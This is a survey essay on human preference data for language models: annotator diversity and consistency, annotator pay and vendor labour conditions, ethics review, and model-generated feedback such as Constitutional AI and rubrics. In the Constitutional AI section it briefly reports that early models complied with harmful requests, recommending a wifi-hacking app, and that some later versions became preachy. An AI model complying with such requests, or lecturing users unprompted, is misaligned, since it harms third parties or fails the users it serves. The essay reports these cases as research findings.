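Even the best model for the US sample came first only 45% of the time when people saw it beside three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no one model will satisfy everybody. That conclusion is reasonable, though 45% is well above the 25% expected by chance with four options.

The DICES results can also be used to argue for using experts instead. Google's in-house safety specialists judged the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the majority of annotators on 34% of them. Only the specialists saw a safety problem in 30% of the conversations, and only the majority saw one in 4%. The specialists write Google's guidelines and presumably know its policies better, including rules the public might not guess, such as those on promoting brands.

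Part of that gap could come from majority voting. If 45 of the 104 annotators considered a conversation unsafe, it would still count as safe. A developer could instead flag any conversation that, for example, at least 30% of annotators considered unsafe. This would probably catch more of the cases that worried the specialists, but also cause more false alarms.

### What variety and repetition cost

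Aroyo and colleagues describe this kind of data collection as "expensive and laborious". The smaller DICES set contains 43,050 ratings of 350 whole conversations. The median rating took two minutes, which comes to roughly 1,400 hours of work. With five annotators per conversation, the same number of ratings would have covered 8,610 conversations.

Varied recruitment alone costs much less. PRISM's annotators earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so paying 1,500 people cost about £15,750 before platform fees and staff time. That is a small fraction of the $500,000 Lambert cites for a small contract. Most of the extra cost therefore comes from asking many people the same question, and a developer can limit that cost by repeating only some prompts, as Meta did.

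Community Alignment was probably far more expensive than PRISM. Zhang and colleagues recruited annotators through a data-labelling platform, which paid them $28 to $90 an hour depending on their education and country. About two thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English, and 44% included the annotator's explanation of their choice. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, so a model can learn more about each person. A subset of 2,215 annotators was balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

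### When the answers are too alike

Varied annotators can express different preferences only if the answers they are shown differ. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four answers are secular, everyone has to choose a secular one, and the data won't show that anybody wanted something else.

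To find out how common this is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing. For each prompt, they chose among an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 and three answers the researchers had prepared, two representing opposite values and one balanced.

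The main analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 models and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to place the answers on both scales. Its classifications of the prepared answers matched the intended values 80–91% of the time.

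People in all five countries varied widely on both scales, but the models' English answers fell almost entirely towards the secular and self-expression ends, a range that included only 41% of people's scores. People whose scores fell outside that range may still have liked the models' answers. The main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, so it doesn't measure how often people were content with it.

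The usual way to produce a set of four answers is to run a model repeatedly with some randomness in its choice of words. On average, only 15% of these sets contained an answer with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values. More randomness did not reliably make the values more varied, since different wording can express the same values.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar ones less likely. They did this by asking a model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Traditional values then appeared in 60% of the sets and survival values in 53%.

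The researchers tested whether the choice of candidate answers affected training by pairing PRISM's prompts with different sets of answers. GPT-4o chose the answer closest to a particular value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained Llama models on those choices. With ordinary sampling, the fine-tuned models expressed the value better than the original model only about half the time, no better than chance. PRISM's own answers, which came from 21 different models, did not help either. With negatively correlated sampling, the fine-tuned models outperformed the original about 70–90% of the time.

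GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, so the experiment does not show that people would like the new models better. The comparison of sampling methods was still fair because the same judge assessed all of them. The results suggest that PRISM's careful recruitment could not make up for answers that were too similar.

The remedy also works for developers who prefer to compare answers from their own latest model, since one model can write all four varied answers. These answers would be less typical of the model's usual output, which might make the comparisons somewhat less useful for training. In Community Alignment, the first set of answers in each conversation included three varied answers and one ordinary one.

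### Whether the disagreements are real

Keeping everyone's judgments makes less sense if many are arbitrary. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether annotations reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question a few months apart.

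They checked PRISM for similar inconsistencies and found 683 cases where the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They attributed 25 to people having no real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot, for example about whether a neutral answer on a celebrity was balanced or evasive. All 44 cases were already known to be inconsistent, so these figures don't mean that most of PRISM is noise.

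PRISM's scoring method may also have caused some of the inconsistency. Annotators moved a slider without seeing the number, and usually judged each opening answer beside several others. A plain greeting could seem good next to a refusal but dull next to a livelier greeting. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider makes people's scores less consistent. Choosing between two answers may be more consistent, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between answers that clearly differ in quality probably reflect stable preferences.

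Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings by 100 people of how harmful various prompts are. One annotator gave 100 out of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not use them to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

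Random answers alone would distort vote shares only slightly. If one in five annotators in the earlier example chose at random, a 60–40 split overall would mean a 62.5–37.5 split among the others. But the inconsistency in PluriHarms was not random, since the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half.

Removing these annotators may therefore not improve the data. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favour strict annotators over lenient ones who think just as carefully. A developer could then remove a legitimate point of view, mistaking it for noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

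Showing annotators a small number of repeated items, which they also suggest, is a cheaper and safer first step. It would help a developer distinguish people who consistently disagree with the majority from people whose answers to the same item change. This works only if the developer keeps each person's judgments under an anonymous identifier, as PRISM did. Their criticism is therefore a reason to keep individual judgments, but not to weight them all equally in training.

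### How far the recommendations got

Google and Meta both reach the third step on the scale of uptake, "piloted". Aroyo and colleagues offered DICES as a benchmark for evaluating safety, and other researchers have used it for testing. *SimBench* (2025) uses the larger DICES set to test how well language models predict how groups of people answer. The training runs that Zhang and colleagues describe were experiments. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues received research access or credits from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, but this support does not show that any of these companies used the results.

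All three datasets are public, so a developer could have trained a released model on them without announcing it, and outsiders would have little chance of finding out. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Lambert also still lists as an open question whether to treat disagreement between annotators as noise or as a signal, which suggests that developers have no agreed way to handle it.

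Another reason to doubt that these datasets contributed much to commercial models is that PRISM contains answers from models available in late 2023, not from a developer's own latest model. To benefit fully from this research, a developer would have to repeat the recruitment with its current model. Its next vendor contract would also have to include targets for the annotator pool, several annotators for some prompts, and delivery of every individual judgment.

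## Pay and working conditions of annotators

A vendor contract can also set annotators' pay. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, wrote a version of Partnership on AI's living wage guideline into its procedures. It is much harder to establish whether annotators received that wage, because most of them work for other companies.

### From guidelines to a company rule

Partnership on AI (2022) based its two-page guidelines on input from vendors, labour organisers, AI practitioners and researchers. *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer* (Jindal, 2022) describes how Partnership on AI and DeepMind turned the guidelines into working procedures.

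DeepMind already had a committee, chaired by someone from outside the company, that reviewed studies of people's behaviour. It followed the rules of university ethics boards, under which participants can leave a study freely and their pay cannot depend on completing a task successfully. Annotation didn't fit these rules because annotators are paid for completing tasks.

DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team led the work inside the company, and Jindal thanks two people there, Antonia Paterson and Will Hawkins. The team and Partnership on AI collected comments from researchers, engineers, lawyers and security staff, tried the rules with two research teams, and then introduced them across the company. Some researchers worried about cost and delay. The team and DeepMind's leadership expected clear rules to save time and produce better data, though Jindal gives no figures for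 either.

Under the new process, every project that involves people starts with the same form. Studies of participants go to the ethics committee, and annotation projects go to reviewers from five internal teams, including legal and security. A project can depart from most of the guidelines if it has a strong justification, but it must always pay annotators a living wage and give them a way to contact the researchers.

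| | Partnership on AI's guidelines | DeepMind's rules (2022) | Gemini report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Above the local living wage | At least the local living wage, with a spreadsheet of local rates | Vendor contracts require at least the local living wage |
| Review | Not among the five guidelines | Internal reviewers check every project | General statement that data meets DeepMind's practices |
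| Instructions | Verified instructions or training materials | Checklist of what to include | Same general statement |
| Contact | Clear and regular channels | Every project must offer a way to reach the researchers | Same general statement |

DeepMind added two rules of its own. Researchers may not reject large numbers of tasks at once without a reason. Such rejections can leave annotators unpaid and lower their ratings on a platform. The company also uses vendors only in regions where annotators receive cash rather than gift cards or vouchers.

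Some of the rules were hard to follow. Certain platforms reveal only an annotator's country, so researchers use the national average living wage. If the living wage is $6 an hour in the capital and $3 elsewhere, and the average is $4.50, annotators in the capital would earn 25% less than they need even though the project followed the rule. Platforms and privacy restrictions also made it difficult to stay in touch with annotators or hire the same people again.

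DeepMind (2022) announced that the new procedures had "enhanced the experience of the people involved", but the case study published the same day says the effect on annotators is difficult to assess immediately. The interviews and surveys it describes were with DeepMind's research teams, who mostly liked the new process. These teams were probably good judges of whether the forms were clear, but they couldn't know whether annotators were better off.

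### The sentence in the Gemini report

The rule appears again in *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the first models of that name. An early version, which HackerNoon reposted, says that DeepMind's practices include "ensuring all data enrichment workers are paid at least a local living wage". A later version says instead that Google's agreements with vendors require payment of this wage.

The new wording is a weaker assurance but probably more accurate, since Google can know what its contracts require without knowing what each annotator received. The later version also describes protections for annotators who judge harmful images, including special training, daily time limits and access to wellbeing support.

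The pay guideline therefore reaches the fourth step on the scale of uptake, "used in a released model", which is further than any recommendation on annotators' backgrounds or disagreements got. DeepMind's company-wide rule suggests that following the guideline may even be standing practice there, but the published evidence covers only one generation of Gemini.

Outsiders can read the guidelines and most of the templates, which Partnership on AI published for other companies to use, but not the vendor contracts, wage figures or payroll records. Jindal says that Partnership on AI is not in a position to audit developers, so the only evidence for the living wage claim is Google's own statement.

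### Inside a vendor

Fairwork (2025) assessed one vendor, Appen, at its site in Cavite, near Manila, where about 1,400 people did data work, including labelling photographs and moderating explicit content. Fairwork is a research project based at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center that scores companies out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Its researchers visited the site, examined company documents, surveyed 129 workers and interviewed 14.

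Fairwork gave Appen 4 out of 10. Appen received one point for paying the minimum wage, two for management and one for worker representation. Fairwork awards a point only if it finds enough evidence that a company meets the standard, so a missing point doesn't prove that the company broke it.

Basic pay was about 644 pesos ($11) a day, 15% above the regional minimum of 560. Fairwork did not find enough evidence that this was a living wage. Appen's managers argued that the benchmark Fairwork used was meant for a whole family, but the foundation that publishes it recommended applying it to each earner. The same disagreement could arise over Google's contracts, since a vendor can choose the lower benchmark and sincerely say that it pays a living wage.

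In the survey, 57% of respondents worried always or most of the time about covering their living costs. Respondents volunteered, so unhappy workers may be overrepresented, but Appen's rules also explain some of the worry. The company can put workers on unpaid "mandatory time off" when a client has no work for them. Managers said this usually lasts no more than a week, though one worker described going months without pay. In a month with 22 working days, one unpaid week cuts basic pay by 23%, to less than the minimum wage for a full month.

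Some projects also measure "tool time", the hours a worker spends actively submitting tasks. Idle time starts counting after two minutes without activity. One annotator told Fairwork that colleagues click each other's mice during toilet breaks.

Appen made 15 changes during the assessment. It gave content moderators ten extra days of paid leave a year and better access to counselling, and stopped using software that could monitor screens. It also clarified how workers can appeal against dismissal, set up a monthly forum with elected leaders, and stopped listing trade union membership among the data it collects about staff. These are substantial improvements for a single assessment, but none raised basic pay or made contracts more secure. Appen described permanent contracts for long-serving staff and paid leave for everyone as near-term goals.

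### Thirty intermediaries

Appen is one of many such companies. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* reports research by SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that studies multinational companies. In 2026 SOMO linked Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia to at least 30 vendors and platforms for data work. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each.

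SOMO relied on public information, so the list is probably incomplete, and it doesn't show which vendor supplied feedback data for which model. Fairwork had assessed four of the 30 vendors, and all scored below 5. Two guaranteed the minimum wage and none guaranteed a living wage. These results suggest that a living wage is unusual in this market, and that a developer who wants annotators to earn one has to insist on it. They don't prove that Google's vendors broke their contracts, because a vendor can pay more on one client's project than on another's.

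Silva quotes replies from three companies:

- Amazon said its supply chain standards require all suppliers to provide safe workplaces and treat workers with dignity.
- Appen said it had introduced new rates that pay everyone at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage.
- Scale AI said its annotators are independent contractors who choose when to work, that safeguards keep their earnings at or above the local minimum, and that Fairwork's evaluation is "overly subjective in key areas".

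Neither Appen nor Scale AI claimed to pay a living wage. Even minimum-wage pay is hard to confirm for people who work through online platforms. In a separate review of 16 platforms, Fairwork (2025) found evidence that most workers earned at least the local minimum wage on only four. Appen and Remotasks, a Scale AI platform, were not among the four, though Appen may have introduced its new rates after the review.

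### Why a developer's rule may not reach the annotator

Money can pass through several companies before an annotator receives it. One annotator interviewed for *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) described being paid for tasks on UHRS, a platform that Microsoft hosts. The vendor Clickworker held the money for 39 days before sending it to PayPal, and the annotator then had to wait until the start of the next month to transfer it to a card. An annotator can therefore wait months for payment even if each company keeps its own agreement.

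Outsourcing doesn't necessarily reduce the developer's control over the work. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) argues that the lead company sets standards and priorities whether it buys the work through a platform or a conventional firm. Appen (2025) told investors that projects for its major US customers use those customers' own annotation tools. A developer whose software records every task could work out how long annotators spend on each one. To check hourly pay, it would also need a contract that gives it access to the vendor's payroll.

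Developers also influence pay through the price they offer vendors. Partnership on AI's *Responsible Sourcing Across the Data Supply Line* quotes one vendor as saying that buyers should "have realistic expectations when they set the price". If a contract requires a living wage but the price doesn't cover it, the vendor has a reason to save money elsewhere, for example by leaving training unpaid.

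Secrecy agreements make violations harder to report. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) found that platforms often give projects nicknames, don't name the client, and require annotators to sign a confidentiality agreement. An annotator who doesn't know that a project is for Google can't know that Google's promise of a living wage applies to their work. DeepMind's rule on contact could solve this problem, but only if the vendor gives annotators a way to reach the developer without going through their manager.

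Payment per task creates another gap, because it covers only the time someone spends on accepted tasks. If the task rate works out at h dollars per hour of paid work, and a share u of the person's working time is unpaid, real hourly earnings are

h × (1 − u)

Outsource Accelerator reported that the 752 platform workers in an earlier Fairwork survey spent about 26.8% of their time on unpaid activities such as looking for tasks and taking tests. At that share, a worker paid $10 per hour of tasks earns $7.32 per hour worked. The developer would have to set the rate at $13.66 for the worker to earn $10.

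Hourly contracts can have the same problem. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British annotator paid $15 an hour, just above the minimum wage. With 12 hours of unpaid training added to 36 paid hours, the rate fell to $11.25 an hour. The pilots that Partnership on AI recommends would help developers estimate how long a task takes, but they wouldn't measure the time people spend looking for the next one.

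Low task rates can also damage the data. Dias found that annotators in Brazil who checked posts for Meta through Appen earned about $0.10 per post and had to check 40 an hour. Under this pressure, some used ChatGPT to classify the posts, so a developer that pays this little may be getting a model's judgments instead of human ones.

An hourly living wage doesn't protect annotators from losing their income when a project ends. In 2023, US annotators working through Appen on the Google model now called Gemini won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after organising with the Alphabet Workers Union. In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, saying it was moving the work to new suppliers for efficiency. The contract had brought in about 30% of Appen's revenue, and Appen cut at least 100 direct employees. Nobody has published the number of freelancers who lost work. The pay rise may have contributed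 to Google's decision, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

Similar disputes have continued. Silva cites media reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic, another vendor, fired US workers on Gemini after they raised concerns about pay and conditions. This is a harder test of Google's rules than the Appen case because it came well after Google adopted the living wage clause, although that clause covers only pay and does not protect workers who complain. In January 2026, workers in Dublin at Covalen, a company whose services for Meta include AI training, went on strike for union recognition and better wages, leave, and redundancy terms.

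In April 2026, Meta ended an AI training contract with the vendor Sama, and more than 1,000 people in Kenya lost their jobs, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *The Hidden AI Workforce Is Being Automated Away*, which cites The Guardian. That month, Down (2026) reported in the Guardian article *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* that Scale AI had paid tens of thousands of people for work that included combing through Instagram accounts and transcribing the soundtracks of pornography.

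Some annotators have sued, and Silva reports that Google and Meta have responded to such cases by denying that they are the employer and pointing to their vendors. The newsletter Breaking Even This Week counted five lawsuits by contractors against the vendor Mercor in the first week of April 2026, including a proposed nationwide class action, after hackers stole contractors' personal data. It also mentions a class action against the parent company of DataAnnotation, another platform. A newsletter is weak evidence about litigation, and filing a claim doesn't prove it. No ruling in these cases has yet made a developer responsible for what its vendor pays.

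### Whether annotation is research on human subjects

Some researchers have proposed protecting annotators differently, by having an ethics board review annotation projects as research on human subjects. In the United States, these boards are called institutional review boards. They apply the Common Rule, a federal regulation that defines a human subject as a living person "about whom" a researcher obtains and uses information.

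Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Fair Pay* that many annotation tasks meet this definition. Labelling hate speech can reveal someone's politics, and labelling emotions can reveal their mood or personality. Platforms also record how long each person takes. In their view, fair pay doesn't settle whether the work could harm someone. Of 703 papers that used crowdworkers and appeared at three language technology conferences from 2015 to 2020, only 14 mentioned approval or exemption by a review board.

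Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, reply that information can come from a person without being about that person. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, and nobody considers them subjects of their own experiments, so a crowdworker who does the same task should not count as a subject either. Otherwise, every research assistant who supplies information to a project would be a human subject. Kaushik and colleagues would protect these annotators through labour law instead.

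They do accept that some annotators are human subjects, for example when researchers randomly assign them to different working methods and compare the results. They also identify a loophole. One team can collect and release anonymous data without studying the annotators, and a second team can then use that data to study them. Neither project needs the review that a single combined study would require. They propose extending the Common Rule to cover the release of data.

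Preference comparisons are a difficult case for ethics review. Choosing the answer with the correct date for a battle gives information about the answer, but choosing between a blunt and a gentle criticism of a religious custom also reveals something about the annotator's own views. If a developer keeps each person's judgments and links them to age or ethnicity, as Prabhakaran and colleagues recommended, the data is more clearly about the annotators, so better documentation strengthens the case for ethics review.

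Institutions disagree about whether collecting data from crowdworkers counts as research on human subjects. Kaushik and colleagues quote Whittier College, whose board may not count questions about products or policies, and Loyola University, whose board counts any published study that collects data by interacting with participants. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports that New York University's board confirmed that building language datasets with crowdworkers is exempt from its oversight, even when researchers experiment with collection methods.

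AI papers still rarely mention ethics review. In *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) found that 10% of NeurIPS papers from 2018 to 2021 that used crowdworkers mentioned it, compared with 72% of psychology papers in 2021. Hawkins, one of the two people Jindal thanks at DeepMind, worked there at the time. Part of the gap exists because psychologists usually study the participants themselves. Among papers that studied people's behaviour, the figures were 45% for NeurIPS and 73% for psychology. The 2021 NeurIPS checklist coincided with a large increase in reports of pay, but mentions of ethics review only rose from 18% to 19%.

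Four papers from 2026 show how differently researchers interpret the question on ethics review in that checklist. All four answered that it did not apply:

- *A$^3$Bench* (2026) said its annotators were not themselves study participants.
- *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) called the annotation "innocuous".
- *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) cited its institution's rules on work for hire.
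- *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) said the annotators were salaried members of the research organisation.

The weakest argument is that the work is harmless. Under the Common Rule, a low-risk study of human subjects can be exempt from full review, but the institutional review board, not the researchers, has to confirm the exemption.

The Common Rule binds only institutions that accept US federal funding or agree to follow it, so most AI companies can decide for themselves whether to comply. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) recommends following the practices of institutional review boards even where no board has authority. DeepMind's separate review for annotation projects comes close to following this advice. It avoids the argument over who counts as a human subject, and its reviewers can require a living wage, but they all work for the company whose projects they review.

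## Feedback written by models and by specialists

DeepMind's reviewers can require a living wage only for judgments that people make, and developers now get many judgments from software. A model can compare two answers or grade one against a list of criteria, and a program can check whether an answer is correct. Most of the recommendations concern data that annotators produce, so their relevance now depends on where people still make the judgments.

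### How Constitutional AI works

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic trained a model to avoid harmful answers without asking annotators which answers were harmful. They started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but that also complied with dangerous requests. They wrote 16 principles for revising answers and 16 for comparing them. The procedure then had six steps:

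1. The model answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply. Asked for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. An instruction based on a randomly chosen principle tells the model to criticise its answer. It replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the problem. It goes through criticism and revision four times for each prompt.
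4. The researchers train a language model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
5. This new model writes two answers to each prompt, and a judging model chooses between them using another random principle. One principle favours the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
6. The choices train a reward model, and the rest of the process is the same as in RLHF.

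The judging model gives a probability, and the reward model learns from it. A 70% preference for answer A measures one model's confidence, not how many people would agree. When the judging model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100% every time, and the trained model's answers became more extreme. The researchers therefore limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

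Human annotators still made 135,296 of the comparisons used to train the reward model, or 43%, all about helpfulness. A model made the other 182,831, all about harm. Annotators also wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts and made more than 18,000 comparisons to test the finished models.

In those tests, annotators found the new model less harmful than models trained on human judgments of harm. Some of the improvement may have come from better instructions rather than from a model judging harm better than people do. Anthropic told the testers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, whereas its older instructions had probably led annotators to reward evasiveness.

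The method does make instructions easier to change. Some versions of the model became preachy, telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote the principles to discourage this, without collecting new human judgments.

Anthropic has since replaced its list of principles with a longer constitution that explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic says in its announcement that Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible answers. According to Lambert, OpenAI also trains its reasoning models to refer to written safety policies.

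### Checkable answers and rubrics

Some tasks don't need a judge. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known solution and reward a match. Developers can also turn such checks into preference comparisons. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". A model writes one poem with that instruction and one without it, and the developer records the first as preferred without anyone reading either poem.

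An annotator's age or ethnicity does not affect whether a sum is correct, but people still choose the problems. A developer who rewards only tasks with checkable answers has decided that tact and tone matter less.

Rubrics extend this approach to answers that no program can check. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, and a judging model decides which of them an answer meets. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt in which a museum curator wants five mysterious artefacts for an exhibition. It requires exactly five artefacts from different cultures and periods, and rewards engaging language. A model often writes the rubric as well. One set of instructions for doing so specifies 7 to 20 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5 for good features and negative weights for common mistakes.

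The weights can determine which answer scores highest. In this invented example, a user asks what their father should eat after a diabetes diagnosis, and each answer's score is the sum of the weights that apply.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives accurate dietary advice | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns that a new diet may affect his medication | 3 | Yes | No |
| Acknowledges the user's worry | 2 | No | Yes |
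| Uses unexplained medical terms | -2 | Yes | No |
| Total | | 6 | 7 |

Answer B wins by a point. If the rubric's author raises the weight of the medication warning to 5, answer A wins 8 to 7. One person can reverse this preference by editing a number, whereas the reversal in the first section's example took a different pool of annotators.

Some rubrics still depend on annotators' earlier judgments. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes rubrics from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The method keeps a rubric only if a model using it picks the answer marked as preferred in the original data. If the original annotators came from a narrow group, this filter will favour rubrics that reproduce that group's preferences.

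### How far models have replaced annotators

Feedback from models is much cheaper than feedback from people. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference comparison costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model-made preference data at equal cost. The model-made data gave good results for as little as $200 to $400. For helpfulness, human data matched it only when the researchers spent about a hundred times as much, and for summarising, human data did not match it at any budget they tested. The price difference alone could explain the helpfulness result, even if each human comparison was about as useful as one from a model.

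NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives an unusually exact figure for a released model: models generated over 98% of the data for fine-tuning and preference training. People annotated only about 20,000 items, and NVIDIA used half of those to train the reward model and for preference training. A reward model applies what it learned to every answer it scores, so those 10,000 items may have had an influence far out of proportion to their number.

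A percentage also does not show how large the human workforce is. Meta said that models produced most of the training data for Llama 3, but *ALMA* (2024) reports that the model's training also used millions of human annotations. Few newer figures are available for comparison because developers now disclose less about their annotators. Anthropic's announcement, for instance, does not give the share of rankings that Claude produces.

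Lambert reports that models have largely taken over writing example answers, except for some of the hardest problems. For preference comparisons, Lambert notes that academic studies find model-made data works about as well as human data, yet leading developers still regard their human data as a competitive advantage. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says, human judgments contain more random error, while a model's errors are more systematic. Adding more judgments averages out random errors but reinforces systematic ones.

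The remaining human work is increasingly specialised. According to Lambert, people are still essential for tasks at the limit of what models can do and for establishing correct answers. Developers hire doctors, lawyers and programmers for this work, often through newer vendors such as Mercor. Specialists in high-demand fields such as mathematics and coding must be booked weeks ahead, which makes it harder still to change the pool partway through a project.

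Hiring specialists changes which details about annotators are useful. When a lawyer rates whether an answer states the law correctly, readers need to know where the lawyer practises and in what field more than they need to know the lawyer's age. But specialists also make judgments that their training doesn't settle. A doctor knows whether a prognosis is accurate, but patients may have different and equally valid views on how bluntly a chatbot should deliver it.

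### What becomes of the questions about annotators

Most of the questions in datasheets and CrowdWorkSheets still have a useful equivalent when a model does the judging.

| Question about annotators | Equivalent for a judging model |
|---|---|
| What did they earn? | None for the model, but the question still applies to people who wrote prompts, rubrics or reference answers |
| What were their instructions? | The principles or rubric, the full prompt and any worked examples |
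| How did the developer select them? | Which model and version it used, and what alternatives it tested |
| What were their backgrounds? | What data trained the judging model, and which groups' judgments it matches |
| How often did they disagree? | How often the verdict changes between runs, models or wordings |
| Could they withdraw their data? | None for the model, but the question still applies to people who supplied prompts or earlier judgments |

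Some of these answers are easier to obtain for a judging model than for human annotators. A developer can automatically record the exact prompt and model version, without asking a vendor for its records. The question about backgrounds is harder to answer, because a judging model may have learned from billions of web pages and from the judgments of annotators at another company.

The two most common requests about annotators are to pay them a living wage and to recruit a more varied pool. When models replace some annotators, a living wage rule still protects every remaining annotator but covers a smaller share of the judgments. A more varied pool has no effect on the comparisons a model makes, unless those annotators' judgments help train or test that model.

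Users also provide human judgments. Lambert describes an interface where people mark a single answer as good or bad, and training methods that can learn from these ratings without a second answer for comparison. No vendor recruits these users, so the questions about pay and screening don't apply. There are still questions about consent, and about representation, since users who rate answers may differ from those who don't.

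### Whose views a judging model reflects

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) measured which annotators' judgments were closest to those of 23 open models. The models rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of work emails on five-point scales. The researchers compared these ratings with 43,402 ratings that 971 people gave the same 7,210 texts. The comments and emails came from Pei and Jurgens's study of annotators' backgrounds.

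The researchers compared the whole spread of ratings because averages can hide disagreement. For one comment about abortion laws, four men chose the second or third point on the scale. Two of the four women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups had the same average. Their measure equals 1 if a model's probabilities match a group's ratings exactly, and 0 if the two lie at opposite ends of the scale.

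Without any demographic instructions, the models matched White annotators best. Among models trained to follow instructions, the average score was 0.047 higher for White annotators than for Black ones, which is equivalent to shifting about 19% of the model's probability by one point on the scale. Every model also matched people with a college degree better than people with at most a high school education, but there was almost no difference between men and women.

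These gaps are modest, and the smaller number of ratings from Black annotators accounts for some of the difference by race. When Occhipinti and colleagues equalised the number of annotators in each group, the gaps shrank, though the groups stayed in the same order for the models trained to follow instructions.

Occhipinti and colleagues then tested an apparently cheap alternative to varied recruitment: telling the model to answer as a member of a particular group. For instruction-trained models, this worsened the match with Black annotators by 0.033 overall and by 0.074 on offensiveness. Black annotators rated comments 0.052 above the average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Telling a model to answer as a woman raised its ratings by 0.039, although women's actual ratings were almost exactly average. Because the models exaggerated or invented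 group differences, the researchers advise against using such prompts in place of recruiting people from those groups.

The study covers only English texts and relatively small models, and doesn't include comparisons between chatbot answers. An earlier study, Elle's *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), found a very different pattern when it tested seven open reward models on questions from US opinion surveys. The models' results were closest to the views of people from the American South and with less formal education.

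The two studies used different models and tasks, one involving political opinions and the other ratings of an email's politeness. Elle's reward models also varied more in how they ranked groups by education than by age or income. These results therefore don't show that judging models always favour educated White people, and a developer has to test its own judging model on the task the model will perform.

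A judge's scores also depend on its base model, the language model from which a developer builds it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Among one-word answers to a prompt for the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

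Christian and colleagues trained more reward models under identical conditions and found that such differences were surprisingly durable. One-word answers are far from normal conversation, but the result applies to human feedback too, so even a carefully recruited pool of annotators doesn't fully determine what a reward model prefers.

### Whether written principles are easier to inspect

With these changes, developers may have bypassed the recommendations about annotators, or they may have found a better answer to the same concerns, since anyone can read written principles. Bai and colleagues argue for the second view because developers often keep their tens of thousands of human judgments private, and even when they publish them, nobody can grasp their combined effect.

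An example in *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) supports this. A user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two answers politely ask what that means. The annotator preferred the longer one and wrote that the shorter one seemed snarky because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. Someone who saw only the preference might assume the annotator wanted more detail. Developers could also solve this problem by asking annotators for their reasons, as Meta did for some of Community Alignment.

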